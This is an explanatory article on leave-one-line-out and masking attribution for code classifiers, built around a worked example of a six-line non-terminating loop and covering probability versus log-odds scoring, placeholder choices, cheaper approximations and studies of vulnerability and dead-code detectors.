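# Leave-one-line-out and masking attribution: finding which lines of code drive a classifier's prediction

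## Code classifiers and the idea of scoring lines

Leave-one-line-out attribution and masking attribution are methods for finding which lines of a program a code classifier's prediction depends on. A code classifier is a trained model that takes source code as input and outputs a score for each of several labels, such as "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable". An attribution assigns each part of an input a number that measures how much that part contributed to the model's output. Leave-one-line-out attribution computes these numbers by deleting one line at a time and rerunning the classifier. Masking attribution replaces part of a line, usually a condition, with a placeholder and leaves the surrounding code in place. Both belong to a family of methods that researchers also apply to images and tables of numbers. Most of the theory carries over to code, but a program may no longer be valid after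 part of it is removed or masked.

### From source text to a score

*Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (Pintore, Piras and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pipeline. A tokenizer cuts the source text into tokens, which are short runs of characters, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Most detectors use byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters and merges the pairs that most often occur together, so common words become one token and rare words become several. The tokenizer also pads short programs and cuts off long ones, so the model never receives the lines beyond the cut.

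An encoder then turns the tokens into vectors. In a transformer, the type of network behind most recent detectors, each layer uses attention to recompute every token's vector as a weighted mix of all the tokens' vectors, with weights that depend on the input. CodeBERT, a widely used encoder for code, has twelve such layers, and after them any one vector can carry information from anywhere in the program. Classifiers therefore put a special token at the start and use its final vector as a summary of the whole program. In the detector from *Line-level Semantic Structure Learning for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2024), a small classification network turns this summary, along with two vectors built from the individual lines, into a single number, which a sigmoid function maps to the range from 0 to 1.

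The classifier's raw output is the logit, z, which the sigmoid function converts to a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of 4 gives 0.98. The inverse is z = ln(p / (1 − p)), so the logit is also called the log-odds. A classifier with a separate logit for each label uses the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. With two labels, this equals the sigmoid of the difference between the logits. The term "probability" is slightly loose, since the formula doesn't guarantee that the label is correct for nine in ten of the programs that score 0.9.

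A classifier assigns the label by comparing the score with a threshold, normally 0.5, which discards much of the information in the score. Szolnoki and Antal (2026), in *JavaVulBench*, trained CodeBERT to detect vulnerable Java methods and tested it on projects absent from the training data. Every vulnerable method scored below 0.5, so the model flagged none of them. Yet its scores ranked vulnerable methods above harmless ones almost as well as the best of the four models trained in the study (0.347 against 0.366 for the area under the precision-recall curve). Attribution should therefore measure changes in the score, since deleting a line may lower a probability from 0.40 to 0.15, a large effect, without changing the label.

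### Two tasks and a running example

Vulnerability detection is the task with the largest literature. The input is usually one function, and the label records whether it contains a flaw an attacker could exploit. Performance on unfamiliar code is still modest. The best model Szolnoki and Antal trained, UniXcoder, reached an F1 of 0.446 on test methods from a random split and 0.298 on methods from unseen projects. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of flaws found.) The older general-purpose models GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 0.42 on a sample of 200 methods from the unseen projects.

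Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, argue that labeling a single function as vulnerable or not is invalid in most cases, because the answer depends on the code that calls it. If every caller checks a pointer before passing it on, a function that uses the pointer without checking it is harmless. A classifier still scores such a function, and attribution will explain that score whether or not the label is valid.

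Non-termination is a cleaner property to predict because it has a standard definition. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition, in which a program is non-terminating if it runs forever on at least one possible input, and terminating otherwise. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every program. Running the program doesn't settle it either, because nobody can observe non-termination in a finite time, as *CWM* (2025) points out. A classifier can still learn to guess well from the source text. *Using Graph Neural Networks for Program Termination* (Alon and David, 2022) trains one that takes the program's syntax tree as input and ends in a softmax over two labels.

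The following program serves as the example from here on. The function `read()` returns a whole number that the user types in.

```
1  int x = read();
2  int step = 0;
3  while (x > 0) {
4      x = x - step;
5  }
6  print(x);
```

Line 1 stores the user's number in `x`. Line 2 sets `step` to 0. Line 3 starts a loop that repeats while `x` is greater than 0. Line 4 subtracts `step` from `x`, and line 5 closes the loop. Line 6 prints the result.

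Suppose the user types 5. The test on line 3 succeeds because 5 is greater than 0. Line 4 computes 5 − 0 and puts 5 back into `x`. Control returns to line 3 with both variables unchanged, so the loop repeats forever. The same happens with any other positive number. If the user types 0 or a negative number, the test fails at once, and the program prints the number and stops. The program therefore runs forever exactly when `x` starts above 0. Sultan and colleagues call a condition like this, which is true of every input that causes an endless run and of no others, an exact divergence precondition. Because at least one input makes the program run forever, the correct label is "non-terminating".

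It is harder to say which line is at fault. Changing line 2 to `int step = 1;` fixes the program, because `x` then falls by one on each pass until it reaches 0. But a `step` of 0 is harmless without a loop that relies on it, and line 4 would work if `step` were positive. Deleting line 4 would not stop the endless run, because the loop would be empty and a positive `x` would never change. The program runs forever because line 1 supplies a positive number and nothing inside the loop on line 3 lowers `x`. Line 6 plays no part. A reader can work all this out by hand, so the program is a useful check on any method that assigns numbers to its lines.

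### Why lines

A programmer who gets only the label "non-terminating" doesn't know which lines are at fault. Alon and David concede that such an estimate alone is of little practical help in debugging, and they went on to build a second network to locate the offending loop. The search is short in a six-line program, but the methods in the dataset used in *On the Use of Fine-grained Vulnerable Code Statements* (2022) average 35 lines, and typically only a few of them contain the root cause of a flaw.

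False alarms make the problem worse. Steenhoek, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap*, had 17 professional developers at Microsoft run a CodeBERT-based detector on their own projects. It produced 170 alerts, with so many false positives that the researchers judged such tools not yet practical. Someone has to decide whether to believe each alert, and a marked line at least gives that person a place to start.

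Line scores can also be used to check the classifier. *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (2026) notes that vulnerability detectors can rely on function length, identifier names and comments, none of which makes code unsafe. A detector that relies on them can still give a correct label. Pintore and colleagues show a function that a CodeBERT detector correctly flagged. The flaw was on line 4, but by their measure lines 3 and 5 mattered most to the prediction. Sultan and colleagues found a related gap in a much stronger model. GPT-5 was right about termination nearly all the time (F1 of 0.98 on terminating programs and 0.97 on non-terminating ones), but a checking tool accepted its description of the infinite run for only 41% of the programs it correctly labelled non-terminating.

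One reason to score lines, even though the model works on tokens, is that token boundaries follow the statistics of text rather than the grammar of the programming language. Li, Deng and Nie (2025), in *TokDrift*, give the example of `.factorial`, which one tokenizer splits into ".factor" and "ial". Adding a space after the dot changes the tokens to "." and " factorial" without changing what the program does. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) found that punctuation marks in code end in the middle of a longer token at least 50% of the time for every tokenizer and programming language it tested, except with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma models, where the rate was 17%. A score for "ial", or for a token that combines two brackets and a semicolon, is hard to act on. Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, argue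 more generally that token scores spread importance over many fragments and that developers do not reason one token at a time.

Programmers, compiler error messages and debuggers already refer to code by line number. One way to score lines is to add up the token scores within each line, as Pintore and colleagues do. The other is to delete each line from the text and tokenize what remains, which avoids having to decide which line a token belongs to when it spans two. The line is still a coarse unit. Line 3 of the example contains both a condition and an opening brace that is closed on line 5, so scoring the condition alone requires a finer-grained method.

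### Ways of getting a score

Line scoring is a form of local attribution, which explains one prediction on one input. Global explanations describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. A line's strong effect on the prediction for one program is little evidence of how the model behaves on others.

Three families of methods produce local attributions. Perturbation methods change the input, run the model again and record how the output changes, so they need only the model's outputs. Gradient methods use the network's internal parameters to compute derivatives, which estimate how sensitive the output is to each token. Attention methods use the weights with which the network combines its inputs. In Alon and David's test program, these weights were high for all three loops, so they did not distinguish the infinite loop from the other two.

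Leave-one-line-out and masking attribution are perturbation methods that remove part of the input. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 existing methods work this way, and that three choices fully specify each one: how it removes a part, which model output it measures, and how it summarises the changes.

Most models cannot accept an input with a piece missing, so a removed piece has to be replaced with something else. For images, researchers have used black pixels, grey pixels and blurring. Covert and colleagues require that the model's output not depend on what the removed part contained. Blurring breaks this rule because large shapes remain visible. In code, deleting a line satisfies the rule, and so does replacing it with a fixed placeholder. Using one placeholder per hidden token does not quite satisfy it, because the number of placeholders still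 depends on the hidden text.

A line's score depends on which output is measured. The natural choice is the score for the label of interest, as either a probability or a logit, but the two can rank lines differently. Suppose that removing a line lowers the logit by 2. If the logit falls from 1 to −1, the probability drops from 0.73 to 0.27. If it falls from 6 to 4, the probability drops only from 0.998 to 0.982, and the line looks almost irrelevant. A third option is the model's loss, its error measured against the true label, which shows whether a line made the prediction more correct rather than just higher.

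Together, the removal rule and the choice of output define a value function, v(S), which is the classifier's output when only the lines in a set S are present. The example program has six lines and so 2^6 = 64 possible sets, few enough to run them all. A 35-line method has about 34 billion, so its results have to be summarized from far fewer runs. The quickest summary compares the whole program with versions that each lack one line, which takes 36 runs for a 35-line method. The most thorough summary in common use, the Shapley value, averages a line's effect over every order in which the lines could be added. Covert and colleagues point out that the one-line-at-a-time comparison neglects interactions between parts. The lines of the example program do interact, because the 0 on line 2 matters only when line 4 subtracts it.

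*I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code* (2022) is an early example of scoring segments of code. It examines classifiers that predict who wrote a program, even after a tool has scrambled the code to hide its author. The procedure removes one segment from the original code, scrambles the rest, and runs the classifier on the result. The segment's score is the difference between the classifier's confidence on that result and its confidence on the full program.

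Any removal rule can be combined with any output and any summary. When two methods disagree about which line matters, the disagreement may come from any of the three, and the only way to find the cause is to change them one at a time. Leave-one-line-out attribution is a sensible place to start because it makes the simplest choice for each: it deletes the line, measures the score for the predicted label, and takes a single difference.

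## Deleting one line at a time

Let P be a program of n lines, and let f(P) be the classifier's output for one chosen label, such as its probability for "non-terminating". The leave-one-line-out score of line i is

s_i = f(P) − f(P without line i)

A positive score means that deleting the line lowered the output, so the line supported the label. A score near zero means that deleting the line barely changed the output. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) describes the same rule, with the same sign, for words in a sentence.

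The label has to stay fixed throughout. If deleting line 3 changes the prediction to "terminating", the calculation still uses the probability of "non-terminating", because subtracting the confidence in one label from the confidence in another wouldn't measure anything useful. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) fixes the label the same way when scoring the sentences and table rows given to a language model with a multiple-choice question.

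The procedure for code has five steps:

1. Cut the program to the length the model accepts, and split what remains into lines.
2. Run the classifier on the whole program. Note the predicted label and its score, f(P).
3. Delete line 1, tokenize the remaining text, run the classifier again and note the score for the same label.
4. Subtract this score from f(P) to get s_1.
5. Put line 1 back, and repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other line.

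When a program exceeds the model's length limit, it is important to truncate it before deleting any lines. Otherwise each deletion would pull in code from beyond the cutoff, and the score would reflect both the deleted line and the added code.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gives the six-line program a probability of 0.92 for "non-terminating". The outputs below are invented for illustration.

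| Deleted line | Output without it | Score | Score in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: `int x = read();` | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 2: `int step = 0;` | 0.61 | 0.31 | 2.00 |
| 3: `while (x > 0) {` | 0.18 | 0.74 | 3.96 |
| 4: `x = x - step;` | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| 5: `}` | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| 6: `print(x);` | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The loop header has the largest score, followed by the line that sets `step` to 0, and line 4 scores little, which fits the hand analysis. Line 1 fits less well, because it scores only 0.02 even though the loop would never start without the positive number it supplies. A classifier could produce these scores without tracking the value of `x` if it had only learned to associate a loop and a zero step with non-termination.

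The six scores add up to 1.17, more than the 0.92 they might seem to divide, because each score measures the effect of deleting one line from the whole program. If lines 2 and 3 raise the output mainly in combination, deleting either one removes their joint effect, so both lines get credit for it. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that multiplies three inputs, 2, 3 and 4, to get 24. Setting any one of them to zero removes the whole 24, so each input scores 24 and the scores add up to 72. The total can also be too low, because two lines that do the same job can both score zero.

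Even if a method's scores added up to the total effect of the lines, that total would not be 0.92, because a classifier also gives some output for an empty file. If that output were 0.10, the scores would sum to only 0.82. Each leave-one-line-out score therefore measures the effect of a separate deletion, not a share of the prediction. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) still converts such scores into shares by setting negative scores to zero and dividing the rest by their sum, which would give line 3 a share of 63% and line 2 a share of 26%. The shares are easy to compare, but they don't show how large the effects are, since a program whose scores added up to 0.01 could produce the same percentages.

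Setting negative scores to zero also discards information. Suppose deleting line 4 had raised the output from 0.92 to 0.95. Its score would be −0.03, perhaps because the classifier associates a subtraction inside a loop with a countdown that ends. The line would then be evidence against "non-terminating". *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar pattern in an image classifier that correctly labelled a cockatoo. The bird's face supported the label, while parts of its white body had negative scores, probably because they also suited the runner-up label, white wolf.

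Negative scores can help debug the classifier. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) looks for deletions that improve a model's decision, in order to find inputs that the model wrongly relies on. If a vulnerability detector misses a flaw until someone deletes a reassuring comment, the comment caused the error. A score of −0.01 doesn't justify that kind of explanation, since any edit can shift the output a little.

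### Probability or log-odds

The last column of the table shows the effect of the same deletions in log-odds. The whole program has log-odds of ln(0.92 / 0.08) = 2.442. Without line 2 the value is ln(0.61 / 0.39) = 0.447, so the line scores about 2.00. Without line 3 it is ln(0.18 / 0.82) = −1.516, so that line scores 3.96. The order of the lines is unchanged, but line 3 now scores about twice as much as line 2, compared with 2.4 times as much in probability.

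The choice between probability and log-odds matters more when the classifier is nearly certain. If deleting a line lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.99, the score in probability is 0.009, less than half that of line 1 in the example. In log-odds the same drop is 6.91 − 4.60 = 2.31, more than the score of line 2, because the probability of the opposite label has grown tenfold. Ranking lines across many programs by probability therefore makes the most confident predictions seem not to depend on any line.

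Zintgraf and colleagues compute the log-odds difference in base 2 and call it the weight of evidence. The name comes from a result in probability theory, which *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) states for loan applications. If an applicant's record of revolving credit raises the estimated risk of default from 10% to 20%, the odds go from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, and the weight of evidence is ln 2.25 = 0.81. By Bayes' rule, this number is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of that record among people who default and its probability among those who don't, with everything else about them equal.

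This reading requires the "without" probability to be an average over the values the missing part could have had. Deleting a line, setting the part to zero, or marking it as missing doesn't produce that average. Zintgraf and colleagues approximate it by filling each removed patch of an image with ten random samples based on the surrounding pixels. A log-odds score from plain deletion is a difference on a convenient scale, not evidence in the strict sense.

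Log-odds is also infinite at probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. Zintgraf and colleagues avoid this by replacing p with (pN + 1) / (N + K), where N is the number of training examples and K the number of labels. Someone with access to the classifier's logits can subtract those directly. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) subtracts log-probabilities, ln p, instead. This suits long generated answers, whose probabilities are tiny, but it doesn't help with a confident classifier, because a drop from 0.999 to 0.99 still gives a difference of only 0.009.

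With more than two labels, a drop in a label's probability is also ambiguous. Softmax ties the labels together, so the probability can fall because the label's own logit fell or because a rival's rose. Suppose a detector's logits are 3 for "buffer overflow" and 1 for "integer overflow", with every other label negligible. The probability of "buffer overflow" is 0.88. If deleting a line raises the rival's logit to 3 and leaves the first unchanged, that probability drops to 0.50, even though the support for "buffer overflow" is as strong as before. Zintgraf and colleagues saw this difference with pictures of elephants. The raw logits for three elephant species depended on much the same regions, while the softmax probabilities depended heavily on the ears, which distinguish one species from another. Raw logits are therefore better for finding what supports a label, while probabilities or log-odds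 are better for finding why the classifier preferred it to the others.

### Classifiers that return only a label

If the classifier is a language model that answers in words, its probabilities may still be available. Cheng and colleagues take the logits for the permitted answers at the point where the answer would begin and normalize them into probabilities that add up to 1. This works only if the model's provider exposes those logits.

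Without probabilities, the simplest score is 1 if deleting the line changes the label and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, with a threshold of 0.5, line 3 scores 1 and every other line scores 0. This leaves line 2 out of the explanation, although deleting it lowered the probability by a third.

If a model's answers vary randomly, a finer measure is to classify each version of the program many times and use the share of runs that return the label. This takes many runs. Even with 100 per version, the difference between a true rate of 0.92 and one of 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.04, which is as large as the difference. The effect of line 2 would be clear, but the effect of line 4 could not be distinguished from random variation. Repeated runs add no information if the classifier always returns the same label for the same input.

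### What counts as a line

The physical line, the text between two line breaks, is the easiest unit to delete, but its contents depend partly on how the programmer formats the code. A programmer may spread one function call over three lines, and deleting the middle one removes an argument but leaves the rest of the call. Another may write `while (x > 0) x = x - step;` on one line, so deleting it removes both the condition and the body. Two layouts of the same code can behave identically when run and still produce different scores. Joining the lines of a split statement before deleting it solves the first problem, but separating the condition from the body of a one-line loop requires a parser.

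Blank lines and comments do nothing when the program runs, but the tokenizer still receives them. Deleting a blank line is an easy control because it shows how much the output changes when nothing of substance does. Scores no larger than that change deserve little attention. When the aim is to check the classifier, comments should be among the lines tested, since detectors can rely on them. When the aim is to help a programmer find a fault, one could strip the comments before the first run, but the scores then explain a prediction on a different text.

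Blocks are the hardest case. In the example there are at least three ways to delete the loop on line 3:

- Deleting only the physical line leaves its body in place and a stray closing brace on line 5. The text is no longer a valid program, a problem that affects many deletions.
- Deleting lines 3 and 5 together leaves a valid program that performs the subtraction once, prints the result and stops.
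- Deleting the whole loop, lines 3 to 5, removes the subtraction as well.

The middle option comes closest to measuring what the repetition contributes. The invented score of 0.74 is for deleting the physical line alone, so it combines the effect of losing the loop with any effect of the stray brace. Line 5 contains only a brace, so its score of 0.06 measures only the effect of leaving the loop open.

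Larger units give steadier results but less detail. Zintgraf and colleagues found that removing a single pixel had a measurable effect on an image classifier, though they had expected none, and that the signs of the scores were hard to interpret. Patches of ten by ten pixels gave clearer pictures, and much larger patches gave blurred ones. The results for large patches were not averages of those for small ones, because removing several parts together can have an effect that no single removal has. Likewise, deleting a block of code can have an effect that deleting any one of its lines does not.

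### Two early applications to code

In *AutoFocus*, Bui, Yu and Jiang (2019) deleted individual statements from a program's syntax tree. They collected 1,023 Java programs from GitHub, covering ten sorting algorithms, and trained a graph neural network to name the algorithm. In this network, each node of the tree repeatedly updates its vector using the vectors of connected nodes. The network named the right algorithm for 85% of 200 test programs.

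The last stage of this network is an attention layer, which gives every node a weight and represents the program by the weighted sum of the nodes' vectors. Bui and colleagues tested whether these weights, which the network computes anyway, indicate which statements matter. They added up the weights of each statement's nodes to get its attention score. They then deleted the statements one by one, along with any statements nested inside, and recorded how the network's confidence in the correct algorithm changed. A deletion could leave variables undeclared, but the network accepts any tree, even if the program wouldn't compile.

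For each test program, Bui and colleagues computed the correlation between the two sets of scores, which averaged 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.26. The average is strong, as they say, but a program one standard deviation below it has a correlation of only 0.39. Nesting probably raises the correlation. An outer loop's score includes the attention of everything inside it, and deleting the loop removes everything inside it, so large statements tend to score high on both measures.

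*AutoFocus* defines the difference in reverse, as the confidence after the deletion minus the confidence before. An important statement then has a large negative value, although the paper treats higher values as more important. The positive correlation supports its conclusion only if the calculation used the size of the change or reversed the sign, and Bui and colleagues do not say which. It is also unclear whether the deletions accumulated. The procedure moves from inner statements to outer ones and backtracks by one statement when the classification turns wrong, which suggests that they did. If so, the later differences start from an already shortened program and aren't strictly leave-one-out scores. The study covers a single task and did not test whether programmers agree with the rankings.

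*I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code*, the authorship study described earlier, deleted segments of C programs before obfuscating them with a tool called Tigress. The obfuscated code was unreadable, so highlighting its influential parts was no help. Deleting segments from the original code connects each clue to code that a person can read.

The researchers tried deleting either a physical line or a program slice, which is a set of statements chosen by following the dependencies between them. Deleting a line often left valid code, but not always. Deleting a slice always did, but slices were often too large to pinpoint the code behind the prediction.

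Using these scores, highlighted features and some manual inspection, the researchers identified four kinds of clue: text strings, the list of included libraries, calls to library functions and the general structure of the code. Some clues were indirect. Tigress hides strings by generating them while the program runs, but it left behind one empty function for every string, so a classifier could still count the strings. To remove such clues, the researchers padded the strings, included every standard library header and added calls to every library function that appeared in the dataset. Accuracy on Tigress output then fell from 24% to 7% for one classifier and from 12% to 6% for the other. Guessing among the 30 candidate authors would achieve about 3%.

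This is better evidence than the correlation in *AutoFocus*, because the researchers changed the features the explanations had pointed to and the classifiers then got worse. It doesn't show how much deletion contributed, since they used both explanation methods over several rounds.

### The cost and cheaper estimates

Scoring n lines takes n + 1 runs of the classifier. The runs are independent, so a computer can process many at once. The computing time hardly matters for one function and a model the size of CodeBERT, but it does for large language models and long files. On documents with about 37 units each, Cheng and colleagues found that leave-one-out was 33 to 36 times slower than a method that needs one run.

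Liu and colleagues reduce the computation in three ways. The first is to store the internal values for the tokens before the deleted part and reuse them, which saves about half of the computation and gives exactly the same scores. This works in a language model that processes text from left to right, because a token's internal values do not depend on later tokens. It does not work for CodeBERT, where every token's vector also depends on the tokens after it.

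The other two are approximations. The first deletes whole groups and then examines only the groups with the largest effects. With ten paragraphs, it might keep the top two and score the sentences inside them. This relies on a group's score being close to the sum of its members' scores, and for paragraphs in a question-answering dataset the correlation between the two was 0.97. The approximation may well be less accurate for code, because lines of code depend on each other more than sentences do, and dropping a low-scoring group may also drop the declaration of a variable that the remaining lines need. The second approximation computes the scores on a smaller model from the same family. Combining such methods made the calculation over 300 times faster for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

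Cheng and colleagues compute leave-one-out scores for a training set of 44,747 questions, then fit a linear formula that predicts each unit's score from the attention it receives. Scoring a new document then adds only 2% to 7% to the time of one ordinary run. For 20 of the 24 models they tested, the formula's top-ranked unit matched evidence marked by people more often than leave-one-out's did. They aimed to match this evidence, which is not the same as explaining the model. If a classifier relies on a misleading comment, an attribution should point to that comment rather than the real flaw.

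Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, offer a mathematical guarantee. Instead of deleting parts of the input, they give each part a variable, w_i, that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (absent). Raising w_i scales down the attention that the part receives. The model's output becomes a smooth function of these variables, and the researchers expand it as a Taylor series around the complete input. Backpropagation, which computes a network's derivatives, gives the linear terms for every part at once. Random combinations of the variables, called sketches, give estimates of the higher-order terms. The researchers then do one exact run for each of the few parts whose estimates look least reliable.

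The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability, which requires the higher-degree terms to shrink very quickly. For every positive number B, the overall size of the terms of degree r must be at most α(B) / B^r, where α(B) does not grow with the length of the input. Under this assumption, the number of model evaluations needed for an error of about ε grows in proportion to √(ln(1/ε)) / ε and does not depend on n. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do fundamentally better.

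For ordinary functions this saves little. With ε = 0.05 the formula gives about 35 evaluations, before an unstated constant factor, and each takes more computation than a normal run. Exact scores for a 35-line method need only 36 normal runs. The savings would come with inputs of thousands of lines. The evidence for stability is also limited. The experiment used 12 short passages and a model with one billion parameters, and although the terms shrank over the four degrees measured, Liaw and colleagues call the test extremely minimal. A classifier whose output collapses when one loop header is deleted may be less stable.

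*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) needs only two forward runs and one backward pass, but its scores don't measure the effect of deleting one line at a time. One run uses the original input, and the other replaces all the tokens under study at once with a neutral marker. The backward pass then divides the difference between the two outputs among the tokens, in positive and negative amounts that add up exactly to that difference. It uses the slope of the straight line between the values from the two runs, rather than the slope at a single point as in ordinary backpropagation.

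*DeltaTrace* and leave-one-out score the inputs to a product differently. If one input goes from 0 to 2 and the other from 0 to 3, their product goes from 0 to 6. *DeltaTrace* splits the 6 equally, giving each input 3. Leave-one-out gives each input 6, because resetting either one to 0 makes the product 0. Scores from *DeltaTrace* would therefore avoid the total of 1.17 in the worked example, but they do not estimate what happens when a programmer deletes one line and keeps the rest.

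Layer-wise relevance propagation is an older shortcut that also needs only one forward run and one backward pass. It starts with the output score and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the values that produced it. You and colleagues compared two versions for transformers, AttnLRP and CP-LRP, with leave-one-out scores for individual tokens, using the language model BERT on film reviews. CP-LRP differs in that it does not pass relevance back through the attention weights. On short sentences, AttnLRP had a correlation of 0.22 with leave-one-out and CP-LRP had 0.52. On full-length reviews the figures were 0.25 and 0.26. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, had correlations of 0.08 on short sentences and 0.04 on full-length reviews. The gap between these last two figures and the 0.65 in *AutoFocus* makes some sense, since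 attention in that network acts once, at the final stage, while BERT mixes its tokens through twelve layers.

Part of the mismatch comes from the way relevance propagation handles multiplication. In the earlier example of 2 × 3 × 4, a network that computes (2 × 3) × 4 assigns the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while one that computes 2 × (3 × 4) assigns them 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out treats the two networks identically because they compute the same function.

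Relevance propagation can still explain a prediction well when it matches leave-one-out poorly. You et al. also removed tokens cumulatively, in each method's ranked order, and measured how well that order separated important tokens from unimportant ones. On the full-length reviews, AttnLRP scored 6.36 and CP-LRP 6.75, while leave-one-out scored only 3.14. Long reviews tend to repeat their verdict, so removing one word at a time can miss words that matter together.

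## Masking a condition with a placeholder

Deleting line 3 of the example removes both the loop and its guard, the condition in the header that decides whether the loop continues. Masking replaces only the guard with a placeholder, turning `while (x > 0) {` into `while (MASK) {`. The classifier still receives a loop with the same body, so masking measures how much the output depends on the guard's content, while deletion measures how much it depends on the whole line.

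Suppose the classifier gives the masked program a probability of 0.70 for "non-terminating" (another invented number). The whole program scored 0.92, so hiding the guard lowers the output by 0.22. Deleting the whole line lowered it to 0.18, so removing the rest of the line accounts for another 0.52, which brings the total to the line's leave-one-line-out score of 0.74. By this measure, the guard's content provides about 30% of the line's effect and the presence of a loop provides the rest. In log-odds the parts are 1.60 and 2.36, which raises the guard's share to 40%. The second part also includes any effect of the stray brace that deletion leaves on line 5, a problem masking avoids because it keeps the opening brace.

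The split depends on which part is removed first. Changing `while` to `if` removes the loop but keeps the test, so the body runs at most once. If the output were then 0.30, the loop's presence would account for 0.62 and the guard for only 0.12. The total would still be 0.74, but the guard's share would have nearly halved, perhaps because a guard affects the prediction more when it controls a loop. Neither order is more correct, so the Shapley value averages over orders.

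### Combining masking with deletion

*DCE-LLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses both operations to find dead code. Its CodeBERT classifier labels each program as normal, as containing unused code (whose results the program never needs), or as containing unreachable code (which can never run). In one example, a program appends text to a string and then tests whether the string is empty. The test always fails, so the lines under it are unreachable.

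To find the lines behind a label, the tool deletes ordinary lines one at a time. For `if` and `while` lines, it replaces the condition with CodeBERT's mask token. Chen and colleagues explain that deleting such a line changes how the program runs and may create new dead code, whereas a masked condition can't be identified as always true or always false. If the original condition made the code unreachable, masking it should lower the probability of "unreachable". The score is the drop in probability, with negative values set to zero because only a drop points to dead code.

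Mixing deletion and masking scores in one ranking can change which line comes first. In the running example, line 3, the loop header, would score 0.22 by masking, while line 2, which sets `step` to 0, would keep its deletion score of 0.31. Line 2 would then rank above line 3. That may suit a programmer, since changing line 2 fixes the program, but the new order comes from a change in the measurement, not in the classifier.

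The tool passes the highest-scoring lines to a language model, which makes the final judgment and writes a repair. These hints helped the language model find dead code. Without them, the tool's F1 fell from 94.0% to 90.3% on unused code and from 96.7% to 93.5% on unreachable code. The loss on unused code came from missed cases, as recall fell from 93.7% to 83.4% while precision rose from 94.3% to 98.4%. It is unclear how much masking contributed, because Chen and colleagues did not test a version that also deletes the condition lines instead of masking them. They created the unreachable code by inserting 62 patterns into existing programs. Although they kept 30 of these patterns for testing, unreachable code that programmers write by accident may look different.

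### Choosing the placeholder

The score of 0.22 belongs to one particular placeholder. The invented outputs below show how other replacements for `x > 0` could change it.

| Replacement | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The model's mask token | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| An unknown token | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| A neutral name, `flag` | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| `true` | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| `false` | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| A language model's fill-ins, averaged | 0.89 | 0.03 |

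The mask token comes from pretraining, when CodeBERT learned to predict hidden tokens from the tokens around them. It is the closest thing to a blank, and a single mask token hides the guard's length as well as its content. But because of that training, the model may partly recover the guard. The loop body subtracts from `x`, so `x > 0` is easy to guess. Most models that generate text from left to right have no mask token, and a classifier fine-tuned on complete programs may no longer handle mask tokens well.

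An unknown token stands for text that the vocabulary can't represent, so it suits tokenizers built around whole words. Many code models use vocabularies that can spell out any text, so the token rarely or never appears in their training. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) tested the unknown token against the padding token, which normally fills up short inputs, on classifiers of English text. They scored words with each token, removed the words in order of score, and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. The unknown token gave the worse ranking in all six comparisons.

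A neutral name such as `flag` works with any model and looks like ordinary code, but it adds information. Nothing in the loop changes `flag`, and a loop whose guard never changes is a typical infinite loop, so the placeholder itself could raise the output. The choice of name can matter too. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (Cito, Dillig and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that looks for the spread of untrusted data and changes its prediction when a variable is renamed from `$content` to `$count`. Not every model is so sensitive. Sultan and colleagues found that anonymizing variable and function names did not affect how well large language models predicted termination.

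Replacing the condition with a constant changes the program instead of hiding the condition. With `while (true)`, the program runs forever on every input, including 0 and negative numbers. With `while (false)`, it skips the loop and always stops, so the correct label becomes "terminating". The original guard counts slightly against non-termination when compared with `true`, and strongly in favor when compared with `false`. Both comparisons are valid, but neither measures the effect of not knowing the guard. The constants would be even worse for dead code, since `while (false)` makes the loop body unreachable.

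### Code filled in by a language model

A language model can fill the gap with plausible code instead of a placeholder. To avoid depending on one guess, input marginalization runs the classifier on several likely replacements and averages the outputs, weighting each by the probability the language model gives that replacement. The average represents what the classifier would typically predict if the hidden part could be anything that fits the surrounding code.

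The original text is usually one of the candidates, however. Suppose the language model gives `x > 0` a probability of 0.95 and spreads the remaining 0.05 over other guards, for which the classifier's output averages 0.30. The weighted average is 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.889, so the guard scores only 0.03, even though swapping in a different guard would lower the output by 0.62 on average. In general, if p is the probability of the original text and g is the average output for the alternatives, the score is

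f(P) − [p · f(P) + (1 − p) · g] = (1 − p) · (f(P) − g)

When p is close to 1, the score is close to zero, however much the classifier relies on the guard.

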